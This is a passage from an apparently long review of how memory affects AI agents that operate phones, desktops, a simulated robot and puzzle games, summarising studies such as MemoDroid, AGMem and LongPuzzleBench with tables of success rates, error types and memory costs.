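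*MemGUI-Agent* addresses the problem within a single attempt. At each step, the model can add, correct or delete facts in a list that stays in its prompt. It stores complete values, such as an exact price, and condenses older steps into summaries. With Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, this method raised first-attempt success from 24.2% to 37.5% and the share of required information that the agent retained and used from 30.0% to 46.8%. But it lowered first-attempt success for the other four Qwen models tested, three of which were much smaller. Those models apparently needed training to manage their own notes.

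Persistent memory looks better suited to failures that come from not knowing an app. A note that N Calendar is a separate app, or that one can select a whole file name before deleting it, would be just as useful on the next attempt. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that stores this kind of guidance for each app. The agent keeps an observation only if the screen supports it and the completed task passes a check against what the phone recorded. On a repeated route deep inside an unfamiliar app, this memory cut the average attempt from 18.5 steps to between 6 and 7. A saving that large could turn many timeouts into successes, but the study measured the number of steps here, not how many failures were recovered.

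### Testing apps with experience from other apps

Software testers also use phone agents to explore apps and find bugs. In *Beyond Static GUI Agent*, Chen, Liu and colleagues added a memory called MemoDroid to five such tools. In their main test, the memory comes from other apps, so the test is not a retry.

MemoDroid stores three kinds of record. *Episodic* records show how a tool used a single function, such as adding an expense. *Reflective* records summarise such attempts and list actions that did nothing, were repeated needlessly or caused a crash. *Strategic* records give a testing plan for an app or a type of app. The tool receives a strategic record when it opens a new app, a reflective record when it gets stuck, and an episodic record when it moves to another function.

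Chen and colleagues built the memory by running all five tools on 60 apps. They then ran each tool on 30 other apps, with and without the memory. Both versions used the same model and had 60 minutes per app. The results are averages of three runs. Coverage is the share of an app's activities (roughly, its screens) that the tool reached.

| Testing tool | Coverage without memory | Coverage with memory | Bugs per app without memory | Bugs per app with memory |
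|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPTDroid | 29% | 52% | 0.50 | 1.47 |
| DroidAgent | 28% | 55% | 0.57 | 1.70 |
| AUITestAgent | 37% | 69% | 1.10 | 1.73 |
| VisionDroid | 41% | 77% | 1.23 | 2.10 |
| Guardian | 40% | 77% | 1.30 | 2.23 |

The gains are large and appear with every tool. Removing the reflective records reduced coverage the most, by 25% to 38%, which suggests that recording unproductive actions helps exploration. Most of the benefit came early, with VisionDroid's coverage reaching 71% with records from only 20 apps.

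The comparison doesn't show how much each tool learned from its own experience, because all five shared one memory, so GPTDroid, a weak tool, had access to what Guardian had found. The tools without memory also received no advice when they got stuck, so a generic prompt to try something else might have produced part of the gain. The 60-minute limit excludes the time spent building the memory, which was about 300 hours if each tool spent an hour on each app.

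In a smaller experiment that comes closer to repeated work, the tools tested five successive versions of one finance app, starting with an empty memory. With memory, Guardian's coverage rose from 30% on the first version to 64% on the last, compared with a rise from 30% to 34% without it. This memory came from the same app and still helped after large changes to the app's interface.

With memory, the five tools also found 49 previously unknown crashes in 200 popular apps, and developers have fixed 35 of them. Without memory, the tools together found 10 of those 35 (counted from the published list). None of these figures measures repeated failures. In testing, repeating a failure can be the goal. For example, saving a transaction without choosing its type crashed a spending app. MemoDroid recorded this, and a tool then tried the same thing in similar apps and triggered similar bugs.

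*Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?* (2026) reports an even larger effect. Its testing agent passed all 12 runs with its full memory and none without it. Hiding only the stored facts or only the stored procedures also reduced the passes to zero, while hiding only the records of past events reduced them to six. If the runs were independent, the drop from 12 passes to none would have a p-value of about 0.0005. But the 12 runs covered only four tasks, so the result shows that those tasks depended heavily on stored knowledge but doesn't show how many other tasks would.

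## Screenshots as memory, and the perception errors they leave

A stored screenshot can show an agent the sidebar icon that leads to a setting, which a written note can only describe. The two phone agents with long-term memory in MemGUI-Bench stored text and action sequences, so that benchmark doesn't show whether screenshots would have helped. In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (June 2026) tested whether screenshots help agents that operate desktop programs and websites, and counted the remaining errors by type.

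### Four ways to fail on a screen

Choi and colleagues sort failures by the stage at which the agent goes wrong:

- In a *cognitive failure*, the agent misunderstands the goal, the next step or whether it has finished. One agent should have been working on the second page of a document but clicked the thumbnail of the third.
- In a *visual state misunderstanding*, the agent misreads something visible. One misread a spreadsheet cell and entered a formula under Total Hours instead of Total Earned.
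- In *hidden operation blindness*, the right action depends on something the screen doesn't yet show, such as a command inside a menu or a keyboard shortcut. An agent that had to create a folder only pressed a shortcut that shows or hides the bookmarks bar.
- In a *grounding error*, the agent picks the right target but misses it, as when a click lands just outside a menu item.

The main test used GPT-5.4 mini on 316 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that uses ordinary desktop programs. The agent saw screenshots and had up to 50 steps. A judge model read each failed attempt and listed every type of failure it found, so one task can count under several types.

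The stored screenshots came from AgentNet, a dataset of recorded computer use, rather than from the agent's own attempts. The experiment therefore tests whether worked examples help an agent, not whether it stops repeating its own failures.

### Fewer misreadings, more missed actions

The baseline agent had no memory. A second version received full screenshots of relevant recorded steps. A third received similar screenshots, each cropped to the region that the recorded action had changed. The last row shows the paper's complete method, Action-Grounded Visual Memory (AGMem), which adds a narrower search and a check for errors.

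| Memory | Tasks solved | Cognitive failure | Visual state misunderstanding | Hidden operation blindness | Grounding error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 18.3% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
| Crops only | 25.8% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% |
| AGMem | 27.2% | 67.1% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

All percentages are shares of the 316 tasks. (The judge also labelled partly completed tasks, which is probably why cognitive failures appear in slightly more tasks than the agent failed.)

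With full screenshots, cognitive failures appeared in about 24 fewer tasks and visual misunderstandings in about 11 fewer. But hidden operation blindness appeared in about 37 more tasks and grounding errors in about 27 more. The agent's overall success rate was 2.1 percentage points higher, which is well within the noise, since the standard error on 316 tasks is about 2.5 points if runs vary as much as Renor found.

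Choi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the content of full screenshots. A full screenshot shows the whole state of a program, which helps the agent work out where it is, but it also fills the prompt with irrelevant buttons and windows. These distract the agent from hidden commands and make it less accurate at clicking.

Cropping the screenshots tests this explanation, and the results support only part of it. Hidden operation blindness fell from 78.8% to 60.3%, as expected if clutter had caused the increase. But grounding errors fell only from 36.1% to 32.1%, still above the rate without memory. The two kinds of state failure didn't rise again, even though the crops removed most of the wider view that was supposed to have reduced them. The agent may have benefited mainly from seeing a relevant recorded action, with or without the rest of the screen.

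The labelling may also explain part of the rise in grounding errors. The judge counts a grounding error only if the agent's reasoning names the right target, so an agent that picks the right target more often has more chances to miss it, even if it clicks as accurately as before. Separating these explanations would require counting misses per correctly chosen target and testing a version of the agent that receives the recorded actions as text, without images.

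### How AGMem stores and shows a crop

AGMem builds its store before the test and uses it in five steps:

1. To make a crop, a program compares the screenshots before and after a recorded action and draws the tightest box around the pixels that changed. It then enlarges the box to the smallest window, panel or dialog that contains it. If nothing changed, it keeps the full screenshot.
2. A model divides the recording into labelled subtasks. For each correct step, the store keeps the subtask label, the action and the crop.
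3. When a new task arrives, a model splits it into subtasks, and the harness selects a small pool of recordings that cover them. Before each action, the agent names its current subtask. The harness looks in the pool for steps that match both this subtask and the part of the screen that changed last, giving the two equal weight.
4. The harness adds the five best matches to the prompt.
5. Before an action runs, a detector model checks the recent screenshots and actions for signs of an error. If it finds one, it blocks the action, and the harness searches a separate *recovery memory* instead. That memory pairs mistakes in the recordings with the steps that corrected them.

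In one task, the agent had to give the first slide of a presentation a Dissolve transition. The settings are behind an icon in the right sidebar. Without memory, the agent guessed that they were in the Slide menu. With full screenshots in memory, it knew to click the icon but got the position wrong. With the cropped screenshot, it clicked the icon.

In a video-streaming task, the recovery memory helped the agent recover from a missed click, though it didn't make the click itself more accurate. The agent missed the Play button, and the dialog closed without playing anything, but the agent treated the task as finished. The detector flagged the error, and an example from the recovery memory led the agent to reopen the dialog with a keyboard shortcut.

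### Gains that the crops don't fully explain

AGMem's success rate was 8.9 percentage points higher than that of the agent without memory and 6.8 points higher than that of the agent with full screenshots. The paper's headline gain of 33.3% is the 6.8-point gain in relative terms. Both gains are unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the improvement came from cropping. The narrower search and the error check together added only 1.4 points, or about four tasks.

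Those same additions halved the rate of visual misunderstanding, from 68.3% to 32.3%. The judge found misread screens in about 114 fewer tasks, but the agent solved only about four more. Most failed tasks had several kinds of error, so removing one may not be enough for the task to succeed. The detector also checks for the same four types of failure that the judge counts, so it may reduce the errors the judge records more than it raises the success rate. Choi and colleagues credit the narrower search for the drop, but they don't test it separately from the recovery memory.

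The agent with AGMem still failed nearly three quarters of the tasks. Cognitive failures remained the most common type, and hidden operation blindness still affected more than half of all tasks. On AgentNetBench, where an agent predicts single actions from recorded screenshots, accuracy was 25.8% without memory, 28.1% with full screenshots and 28.8% with AGMem, so the complete method improved on full screenshots by only 0.7 percentage points.

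The paper's results section introduces a comparison of token use but gives no figures. Crops are smaller than screenshots, but AGMem also runs a detector before every action and has to replace each blocked action, so we don't know whether it uses less compute overall than full screenshots. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give a sense of the possible savings in *Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents*, where they report that a recorded trajectory often exceeds 15,000 tokens. They compress each trajectory into eight numerical vectors that the model reads in place of text or images. On OSWorld, this raised one small model's success rate from 3.9% to 8.9% and a stronger one's from 18.1% to 20.9%. Choi and colleagues say their full-screenshot baseline follows this work, but it omits the compression, so its weak results aren't evidence against the compressed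 version.

### Crops do worse on phones

An outside test in October 2026 contradicted the earlier result, with crops doing worse. In *Learning How to Remember*, Roh, Park and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, one successful recorded step at a time on three phone benchmarks. They varied only how the agent saw that step, so better retrieval can't explain the differences in results between text and images.

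| How the agent saw the recorded step | AITW | LearnGUI | MobileMiniWoB++ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Not at all | 41.9% | 23.5% | 58.7% |
| Text description | 48.8% | 35.6% | 53.3% |
| Full screenshot | 49.3% | 37.4% | 57.6% |
| Text and full screenshot | 47.1% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Crop, as in AGMem | 45.4% | 28.4% | 52.2% |
| Text or screenshot, chosen at each step | 51.4% | 38.1% | 63.0% |

The crop did worse than the full screenshot on all three benchmarks, and by 9 points on LearnGUI. AITW and LearnGUI score single actions, while MobileMiniWoB++ scores 92 complete tasks, so a difference of a few points there comes from only a few tasks.

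The test covers only AGMem's crops, without its subtask search or recovery memory. The conditions also differ in ways that favour full screenshots, since a phone screen holds less than a desktop and one extra screenshot clutters a prompt less than several do. Cropping may help only when there is a lot of clutter. Adding a text description to the screenshot lowered the LearnGUI score by more than 10 points, so too much context did harm the agent in one case.

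A small trained program that chose between text and screenshot at every step produced the best results. Images had a larger advantage over text on crowded screens and after the first step of a task. Their advantage was also larger for actions involving navigation or task status than for taps and swipes, whose success depends on position. Images therefore seem to help an agent more in deciding what to do than in choosing where to tap or swipe.

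### A robot that returns to stored coordinates

Robot tasks make it easier to see the difference between knowing what to do and measuring positions accurately, because a few millimetres can decide whether a part fits. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot in November 2026. The model received camera images and the positions of the robot's hands, and replied with the next hand positions. After each training attempt, it rewrote a text memory of at most 32 kilobytes, which the researchers froze before the test.

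The robot succeeded in 46.7% of 510 test scenes without this memory and 81.7% with it. Both versions had a description of the task's stages, written from one demonstration. The memory held general lessons and coordinates from earlier attempts, with a warning that those coordinates might not apply to another scene.

Replaying stored coordinates was no more common among failures than among attempts in general. An attempt counts as a replay if at least a quarter of the robot's arm movements ended within a centimetre of a stored position. Of the 93 failures with memory, 41 (44%) met this definition. Across all 510 scenes, the median share of such movements was also a quarter, so roughly half of all attempts met it, including successful ones.

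The benefit of replay depended on whether the objects had moved. In seven of the 26 tasks, they were always in the same place. In successful attempts at those tasks, a median of 76% of the robot's movements used stored positions, compared with 3% for the robot without memory. On the four tasks that require the most precision, all with fixed positions, the success rate rose from 11.3% to 82.5%. The robot could return to a position that had worked, so it didn't need to measure that position accurately from the images.

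Stored coordinates could be too coarse even when positions were fixed. When the robot had to tighten a nut, its memory contained positions from successful attempts that were only a few millimetres from those of stalled attempts. In all 14 successful attempts and all six failed ones, the robot took more than half of its movements from stored positions. The memory brought it close to the right place, but the robot couldn't use it to determine which of two nearly identical positions would work on that attempt.

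The general lessons mattered more when objects moved. On 15 tasks that mixed familiar and new layouts, the robot succeeded in 83.1% of scenes with familiar layouts and 87.5% of those with new ones. In its successful runs on new layouts, a median of 11% of movements came from stored positions. In a fairer comparison on 95 scenes from tasks with varying layouts, the robot succeeded in 64 scenes without the memory and 81 with it.

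Some lessons were doubtful because the camera images didn't show what had happened. In four of seven training successes at putting pens in a holder, the simulator registered success only after the robot nudged a pen that already seemed to be inside. The nudge was stored in memory as a recommended step, with a caveat that it might not have caused the success. In the test, the robot succeeded in 5 of 20 scenes with the memory and 3 of 20 without it, so the lesson may have been useless rather than harmful.

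Memory helped with an ambiguous view when it included a way to get a better one. While learning to put a peg in a hole, the robot noted that a peg can seem aligned in one camera and still be centimetres above the opening, so it should check both wrist cameras during the descent. Success on this task rose from 20% to 85%, though the stored coordinates must have contributed too.

Saving images did not measurably improve success over text memory alone. Yao and colleagues tested several forms of memory on the high-precision tasks, each over 40 attempts, while the memory was still developing. The robot succeeded in 15.0% of attempts without working memory and 47.5% with text memory. Success stayed at 47.5% when the robot could also look up old camera frames, which it did in only three attempts. Keeping every image in one continuous conversation gave 45.0% and used 6.10 million tokens per attempt,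 compared with 2.86 million for text alone. With only 10 attempts per task, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit from images.

### Drawing characters from a picture

*Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (Wu and You, 2026) describes an agent, Claude Opus 4.7, that was shown the correct image of each character and wrote a Python program to draw it. The agent could compare its drawing with the original and revise it once. The 668 items began with 135 *radicals*, the parts from which characters are built, followed by characters with increasing numbers of strokes. One person graded all the drawings without knowing which group they came from.

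A second agent maintained the memory between batches and chose which failed items to retry. The five groups differed in what they stored, and two also received each stroke's start and end points, the number of strokes and how the strokes join.

| What the group stored | Stroke positions supplied | Success on first attempt | Final success | Retried items recovered |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | No | 32.8% | 32.8% | no retries |
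| Notes | No | 37.4% | 39.2% | 12 of 45 |
| Notes and reusable drawing functions | No | 35.6% | 36.5% | 6 of 56 |
| Notes and strokes described on a grid | Yes | 49.7% | 54.6% | 33 of 87 |
| Notes and reusable drawing functions | Yes | 53.7% | 57.8% | 27 of 107 |

The range from 32.8% to 57.8% greatly exaggerates the effect of memory because the two highest groups had been told where the strokes went. One was told because of a setup error, and Wu and You then added the other for a fair comparison. Final success also includes retries, which the group without memory never had, so the retries have no reset baseline.

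First attempts by the groups without stroke positions are the best measure of memory. Notes added 4.6 points (p = 0.008), and notes with drawing functions added 2.8, which could be chance. By the end, the group with only notes had 5,111 lines of them, and the group with functions had 251 functions. On the last 300 items, which were the hardest, the group with functions succeeded 22.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the group with only notes and 15.0% for the group with neither. Functions for drawing radicals may well become more useful as characters contain more radicals, but the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results.

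Supplying the stroke positions had a much larger effect, raising first-attempt success from 35.6% to 53.7% with the same type of memory. The positions were already visible in the picture, so the agent's main difficulty was probably reading them precisely enough to reproduce them, though being given the stroke count and joins may also have helped. Notes on earlier characters can't supply the positions for a new one, because each character has its own geometry. They can include warnings about recurring confusions, and one checklist included a warning against drawing a similar-looking character.

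### What to remember and what to measure again

Memory can reduce a perceptual error when the missing information stays true between attempts, such as which icon opens the transition settings or the need to check a peg from two angles. Among the screen failures, hidden operation blindness fits this description best, but so do some visual misunderstandings, such as not recognising a dialog the agent has seen before. A short text is often enough for these, and an image helps when the control is hard to describe. *MementoGUI* (2026) found that removing cropped images from an agent's working memory made it perform worse with both models tested, even though the agent kept its text summaries.

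Position is different because the agent usually has to measure it again. A stored coordinate works until the window or the peg moves, and then the agent has to find the target in the current image. On WebForge, a set of web tasks with many small click targets, Choi and colleagues found grounding errors in 70.0% of tasks. The agent solved one of the 50 tasks (2.0%) whether it had no memory, full screenshots or AGMem. Such a low score leaves little room to detect harm but plenty of room for improvement.

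Wu and colleagues argue that small models gain less from memory because they misclick so often that good advice is wasted. This is plausible, but their results are uneven. Averaged over nine groups of web tasks, memory added 5.8 points for their smallest model, 19.4 for a medium-sized one and 11.4 for the largest. They also didn't count missed clicks. Counting them would need care, since a planning failure can look like a missed click when the record shows only where the agent clicked.

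Better vision wouldn't fix every remaining error. If no camera shows whether a pen is inside the holder, the robot needs another view or a physical test. Memory can help the robot choose that test, but it still has to check the current scene to find out whether the pen is there.

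## Puzzle dead ends that agents rebuild despite remembering them

An agent can see every piece on a board and still lose, because a legal move may use up something it will need later. *LongPuzzleBench* (September 2026) tests this with 114 levels from six puzzle games, grouped into 16 *objectives* of one to ten levels, each from a single game at a single difficulty. The agent works from screenshots, has 60 minutes per objective, and decides when to restart. One person playing under the same conditions solved all 16 objectives. The researchers also restarted agents after failures, with and without a record of the failed attempt.

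### How a promising move loses the level

In Bolt Unscrew, the player must remove every board from a panel. Screws hold the boards, and a screw can move only into a free hole. A board falls when nothing holds it.

In an invented example of the trap, a panel has two free holes and two boards, each held by two screws. The holes behind a board stay blocked until it falls. The player moves one screw from the first board into a free hole. Moving that board's other screw next would fill the second hole, but the board would fall and open two more, enough for the second board's screws. If the player instead takes a screw from the second board, each board hangs from one screw, which looks like progress. But both free holes are now full, so the remaining screws have nowhere to go and the level is lost.

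The game doesn't warn the agent that the level is lost, and later moves fail. The researchers detect these dead ends with a program, hidden from the agent, that checks whether any screw can legally move.

On the first hard level, which has 24 boards, the agent's usual path and a known solution both remove four boards in three moves and leave two free holes. The solution's next move drops three more boards and opens a hole. In 10 of 12 retries, the agent instead filled both holes and got stuck with 20 boards still attached. Across all retries, agents made 73 moves with one free hole left, and 55 of those moves ended the level. In 28 of the 55, the agent justified the move by saying it would release a board, so it had considered the consequences but predicted them wrongly.

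The human player reached a dead end in 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew levels (75%), compared with 173 of 439 (39%) for the agents. Dead ends are therefore a normal part of learning the game, and it matters more whether the player does something different on the next attempt.

### Three kinds of memory and the same dead end

To test this, the researchers took 24 failed attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol at hard Bolt Unscrew levels and restarted each level three times from the same board. The agent retried once with the earlier attempt erased, once with its full history, and once with its own summary of the failure, which covered what it had done, the suspected cause and a strategy for the next attempt. A follow-up repeated the test on six failures with GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna.

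| What the agent kept | Levels solved, main study | Levels solved, follow-up | Same dead end again, follow-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 of 24 | 0 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Full history | 0 of 24 | 0 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Its own failure summary | 0 of 24 | 0 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

None of the 126 retries completed the level. In the main study, 79% ended in the same dead end as the earlier attempt, and agents with the full history returned to that dead end at least as often as agents without the history. The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. When the researchers ran 15 of the follow-up retries again, eight ended differently.

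The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because each retry had only 300 seconds. In a related test with the same limit, no run took more than 24 actions. The known solution to the first hard level takes 16 moves, or about 32 clicks, since a move normally needs one click on the screw and another on the hole. Even an agent with a perfect plan might have run out of time. The return to the same dead end is better evidence, because an agent can reach it in a few moves.

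For 20 of the 24 failures, the first move differed between the memory conditions, so the agents weren't replaying a fixed sequence. Most retries still ended in the old dead end.

The failure summaries may not have helped because they missed the cause of the failures. All 24 attributed the failure to execution or missing observations, such as a click that had not registered. None identified the lack of free holes or included a different plan, and fifteen contained instructions to continue with the plan that had failed. The experimental setup may partly explain this, since many of the recorded histories stopped before the final screen of the dead end, but several of them already showed the holes filling up.

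A stored misdiagnosis can't fully explain the repeated failure, because agents with no memory of the attempt also rebuilt the dead end. These agents didn't write useful notes about this failure. The test doesn't show whether they could have used one, because no agent received a correct note, such as "keep the last hole free unless the next move drops a board".

### Recognising a lost board

The researchers also placed GPT-5.6 Sol directly on 24 boards that were already lost. Without a hint, it restarted and got back to a playable board in 8 runs. In 16 runs it treated the rejected moves as its own clicking errors and tried other targets.

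In a second condition, the prompt added that normal play could no longer complete the level and that "recovery is required before progress can continue". Recovery rose to 23 of 24 runs, and the agent blamed its clicks in only 3. Also naming the restart button made no difference (22 of 24). The agent never restarted a board that could still be solved. It therefore knew how to restart but, without the added text, had not worked out that it needed to.

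This result holds for one game. In Nut and Bolt, where the player sorts nuts into single-colour stacks, none of the three GPT-5.6 models recovered from a dead end in 27 trials, with or without the hint.

Agents didn't plan better after restarting. Of the 45 runs that recovered after a hint, 34 built a new dead end, typically about two minutes later. In 29 of those 34, the agent had made visible progress first. The agent learned from the hint that the board was lost, but not why.

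A further experiment gave the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, a card explaining each game's legal moves and constraints, but no solutions to any level. The researchers quizzed the agent on the rules during play. With the card, it stated 88% of the rules correctly at the end, compared with 43% without it, but it completed only 60% of levels, compared with 50%. When a program handled the menus and the agent only had to make the puzzle moves, the card added only 3 percentage points to levels completed. Neither gain is precise, because each condition had only one session per objective. Across all conditions, the agent could state every rule at the end of 16 sessions, but it still left levels unsolved in 7 of them.

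### Why sharper vision would not be enough

The researchers conclude that agents judge a move by the progress it makes on the screen and overlook the options it removes. An agent can see the free holes and can learn from a rule card that a screw needs one. But to avoid the dead end, it must also predict whether the next few moves will open another hole before the last one fills. The screen doesn't show whether this will happen, so the agent couldn't find out by reading it more accurately.

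Maze Paint, a game without dead ends, provides some support. The player slides a ball to paint every cell, and late in a level must often cross painted cells to reach the remaining ones. While painting the last fifth of the board, 30% of the valid moves in unsolved attempts returned to an earlier state, compared with 6% in solved attempts. The unsolved levels may have been harder, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Replacing one wasteful move with an optimal one made almost no difference (4 completions in 27 against 3), as one would expect if the agent had trouble with the whole sequence of moves.

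*LongPuzzleBench* didn't test agents with a perfect description of the board, but *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) did and found that it helped slightly. GPT-6.1 Terra copied the board exactly for 97.2% of a set of puzzles. It solved 22.8% with its first answer when it saw an image and 24.3% when it received an exact text version. With up to five answers and visual feedback, the text version raised success from 39.6% to 42.6%, so the model still failed more than half of the puzzles.

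A model that gains little from text may still see poorly, though. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) compared Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes and can get them stuck, with mazes in which every move is reversible. One small model, InternVL3.5-8B, solved at most 5.3% of Sokoban levels with either images or text. On mazes with feedback after each move, it solved 65.8% from text but only 8.9% from images, so its poor planning in Sokoban had hidden a serious problem with vision. The larger commercial models solved at least 82% of the mazes with either kind of input, so this objection applies mainly to weaker models.

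Interpreting the screen still matters at the dead end. A rejected move looks the same whether the click missed or the puzzle can no longer be solved. In most programs, an agent is right to suspect a missed click first. It could tell the two apart by looking for an empty hole or checking whether any other screw still moves. In 7 of the 8 runs that recovered without a hint, the agent worked out that the holes were full. More accurate clicking might also help, because an agent that seldom misses has less reason to suspect a missed click.

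### Wrong explanations stored as lessons

Agents misdiagnose failures in other kinds of work too. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *self-confirmation trap* for a stored lesson that reinforces the error behind a failure. In its example, an agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the airline's rules forbid, and the system rejects the payment. The agent concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order, and stores advice to reorder them and try again. Like an agent that blames its clicks, it keeps the bad plan and changes only how to carry it out.

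Zhu and colleagues measured the harm caused by wrong lessons in memory on retail customer service tasks. They chose cases where the agent's memory search had returned a lesson that human reviewers confirmed was wrong. The agent, running on MiniMax-M2.1, then did the same tasks with the lesson kept, removed or corrected.

| The wrong lesson | Runs that repeated the error | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
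| Kept | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

This is a direct count of repeated failures, which few memory studies provide. With 60 runs per condition, the 30-point drop between keeping and correcting the lesson is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 10-point difference between removing and correcting it could be. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many different tasks the runs covered. They also selected the cases because the lesson was wrong, so the figures don't show how often memory causes this kind of failure.

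They also tested a vote to keep such lessons out. Two different models each attempt a task twice, a third model compares the four attempts and drafts lessons, and the harness stores a lesson only if the first two models both approve it. On a set of lessons that people had graded, the vote rejected 88% of the wrong ones and kept 82% of the correct ones. However, it can't catch a mistake that the models share. If both models read a rejected move as a missed click, they would approve a bad lesson based on that misreading.

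Stronger models also store wrong explanations. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents learn only from failed attempts, without telling them that the attempts had failed. When the researchers checked the stored lessons by hand, they found that with GPT-5.6 Sol, between 24.6% and 39.0% of the memory updates misidentified the cause of the failure, depending on the environment. Other updates turned a sound observation into a bad rule, for example by changing "go back before a new search" into "always go back from a results page".

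Correct lessons also had limited value. When Zhao and colleagues kept only lessons they had verified, agents in all five setups did modestly better on the tasks the lessons came from, but in four of the five they ended no better than agents without memory on new tasks. The lessons were too closely tied to the steps of the original task. Agents that learned from successful attempts improved more on new tasks, in line with Anthropic's test of failure-only notes.

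Another remedy is to tell the agent more specifically what went wrong. Dixit and colleagues wrote a program that listed every ineffective or repeated command in a failed AlfWorld attempt and gave the agent the list before it wrote its note. On the 16 tasks where Reflexion's notes had kept repeating, 86% of the new notes named the right object, but the agent solved only one more task than it had with its memory wiped. For Bolt Unscrew, a list of rejected moves would repeat the evidence that agents already misread. A count of the free holes after each move would probably be more useful, but nobody has tested that.

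### Playing with and without code

In a separate comparison, *LongPuzzleBench* tested ten models with and without the ability to write and run code. In the screen-only version, the agent could only look at screenshots, click, drag and press keys. In the code version, it could also use programs to analyse screenshots and search for a solution, but it still had to make every move through the game's interface. The success rates below give each of the six games equal weight.

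| Model | Success, screen only | Success with code | Change in points | Objectives abandoned, of 16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.7% | 91.7% | 0.0 | 0 → 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.8% | 80.0% | −2.8 | 0 → 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.1% | 88.3% | +17.2 | 1 → 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.7% | 70.6% | +13.9 | 0 → 0 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 67.2% | +13.3 | 2 → 1 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 53.9% | 76.1% | +22.2 | 0 → 0 |
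| GPT-5.6 Terra | 48.3% | 45.0% | −3.3 | 9 → 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45.0% | 39.4% | −5.6 | 10 → 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33.9% | 36.1% | +2.2 | 11 → 12 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 33.9% | 39.4% | +5.5 | 2 → 0 |

Six models did better with code, three did worse and one did the same. Of the three that did worse, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna each solved one fewer objective, and GPT-6 Sol solved 13 in both versions but scored lower because of how the games are weighted. Each model played each objective once, so differences this small could be chance. All three also abandoned more objectives when they had code, which may have contributed.

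Where code helped, it mostly saved time. An agent could copy the board into a program, search for a solution and play it back in a single step. On Maze Paint's hard levels, GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of time after nine of ten levels when it had only the screen, but finished all ten in 18 minutes with code. The search program did the planning, so a higher score with code doesn't mean the model plans better.

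Even with code, no model cleared more than four of the eight levels in the hard tier of Bolt Unscrew, in either version. A puzzle with overlapping boards that fall may be harder to turn into a searchable program than one on a grid of cells, though the researchers didn't test this.

In both versions, agents kept their history within an objective and carried nothing over to the next. Because the comparison did not vary memory, it does not show whether memory is more helpful to agents that use code than to those that use only the screen.

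### GPT-6 Astra on its eighth attempt

The memory test used only GPT-5.6 models on one game and did not include the strongest model in the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.7% and completed 15 of the 16 objectives, missing only the hard tier of Bolt Unscrew.

The fourth hard level has 14 boards and four free holes. With code enabled, GPT-6 Astra filled all four holes without removing a board, and repeated that dead end in each of its first five attempts. This looks much like the retries of the weaker models, except that GPT-6 Astra eventually escaped, clearing the level on its eighth attempt. In the screen-only version, it reached this level with two minutes left and had no real chance to recover. The human player made the same opening mistake once, then changed the opening, removed 12 boards on the second attempt and cleared the level on the third. The difference between three attempts and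 eight means little because the model and the person each had only one run. But the model's run shows that a frontier model can repeat a failure several times in a session even when it has just seen that failure.

GPT-6 Astra has no general weakness at long puzzles. On the hardest Nut and Bolt level, it needed 65 changes to the stacks and no resets in the screen-only version, while the human needed 431 changes and 17 resets. Progress in that game stays visible as finished stacks. ARC Prize also observed that on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra wrote down game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state.

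GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the memory test, did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when OpenAI had the harness retain its reasoning. The harness retained that reasoning within a single run of play, whereas the Bolt Unscrew agents remembered an earlier attempt and had misunderstood why it failed.

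## What memory costs in tokens, time and storage

In *LongPuzzleBench*, agents used tokens to write and read failure summaries, but retries with those summaries solved no levels. A memory uses about the same resources whether or not it helps. Most studies report the tokens an agent uses on its task, which are only part of the resources required.

### Where the cost falls

| Cost | What it pays for | Included in tokens per task? |
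|---|---|---|
| Writing | A model reads the finished trajectory and writes a note | Often not |
| Checking and reorganising | A model tests, merges, corrects or deletes notes, sometimes in an offline review | Often not |
| Searching | The harness looks for relevant notes, sometimes with extra model calls | Only if the agent itself searches |
| Reading | The chosen notes take up space in the prompt | Yes |
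| Carrying | The harness sends the same notes again at every later step | Yes, but usually without any discount for repeated text |
| Storing | Disks hold the notes, the search index and the logs | No |

A model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the whole prompt at each step, including any notes from memory. These repeated tokens are easy to overlook. A 250-token note that enters the prompt at the first of 20 steps adds 5,000 input tokens in total.

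Writing and reorganising memories often takes the most tokens and time. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) found that most of the healthcare memory systems it tested used most of their tokens to build the memory. Some took more than five times as long to build as plain retrieval, though the time per question differed little. *Use and Disuse* (2026) reports that, in tests of tool use, about 73% of Mem0's cost came from tokens the models produced, mostly while writing memories.

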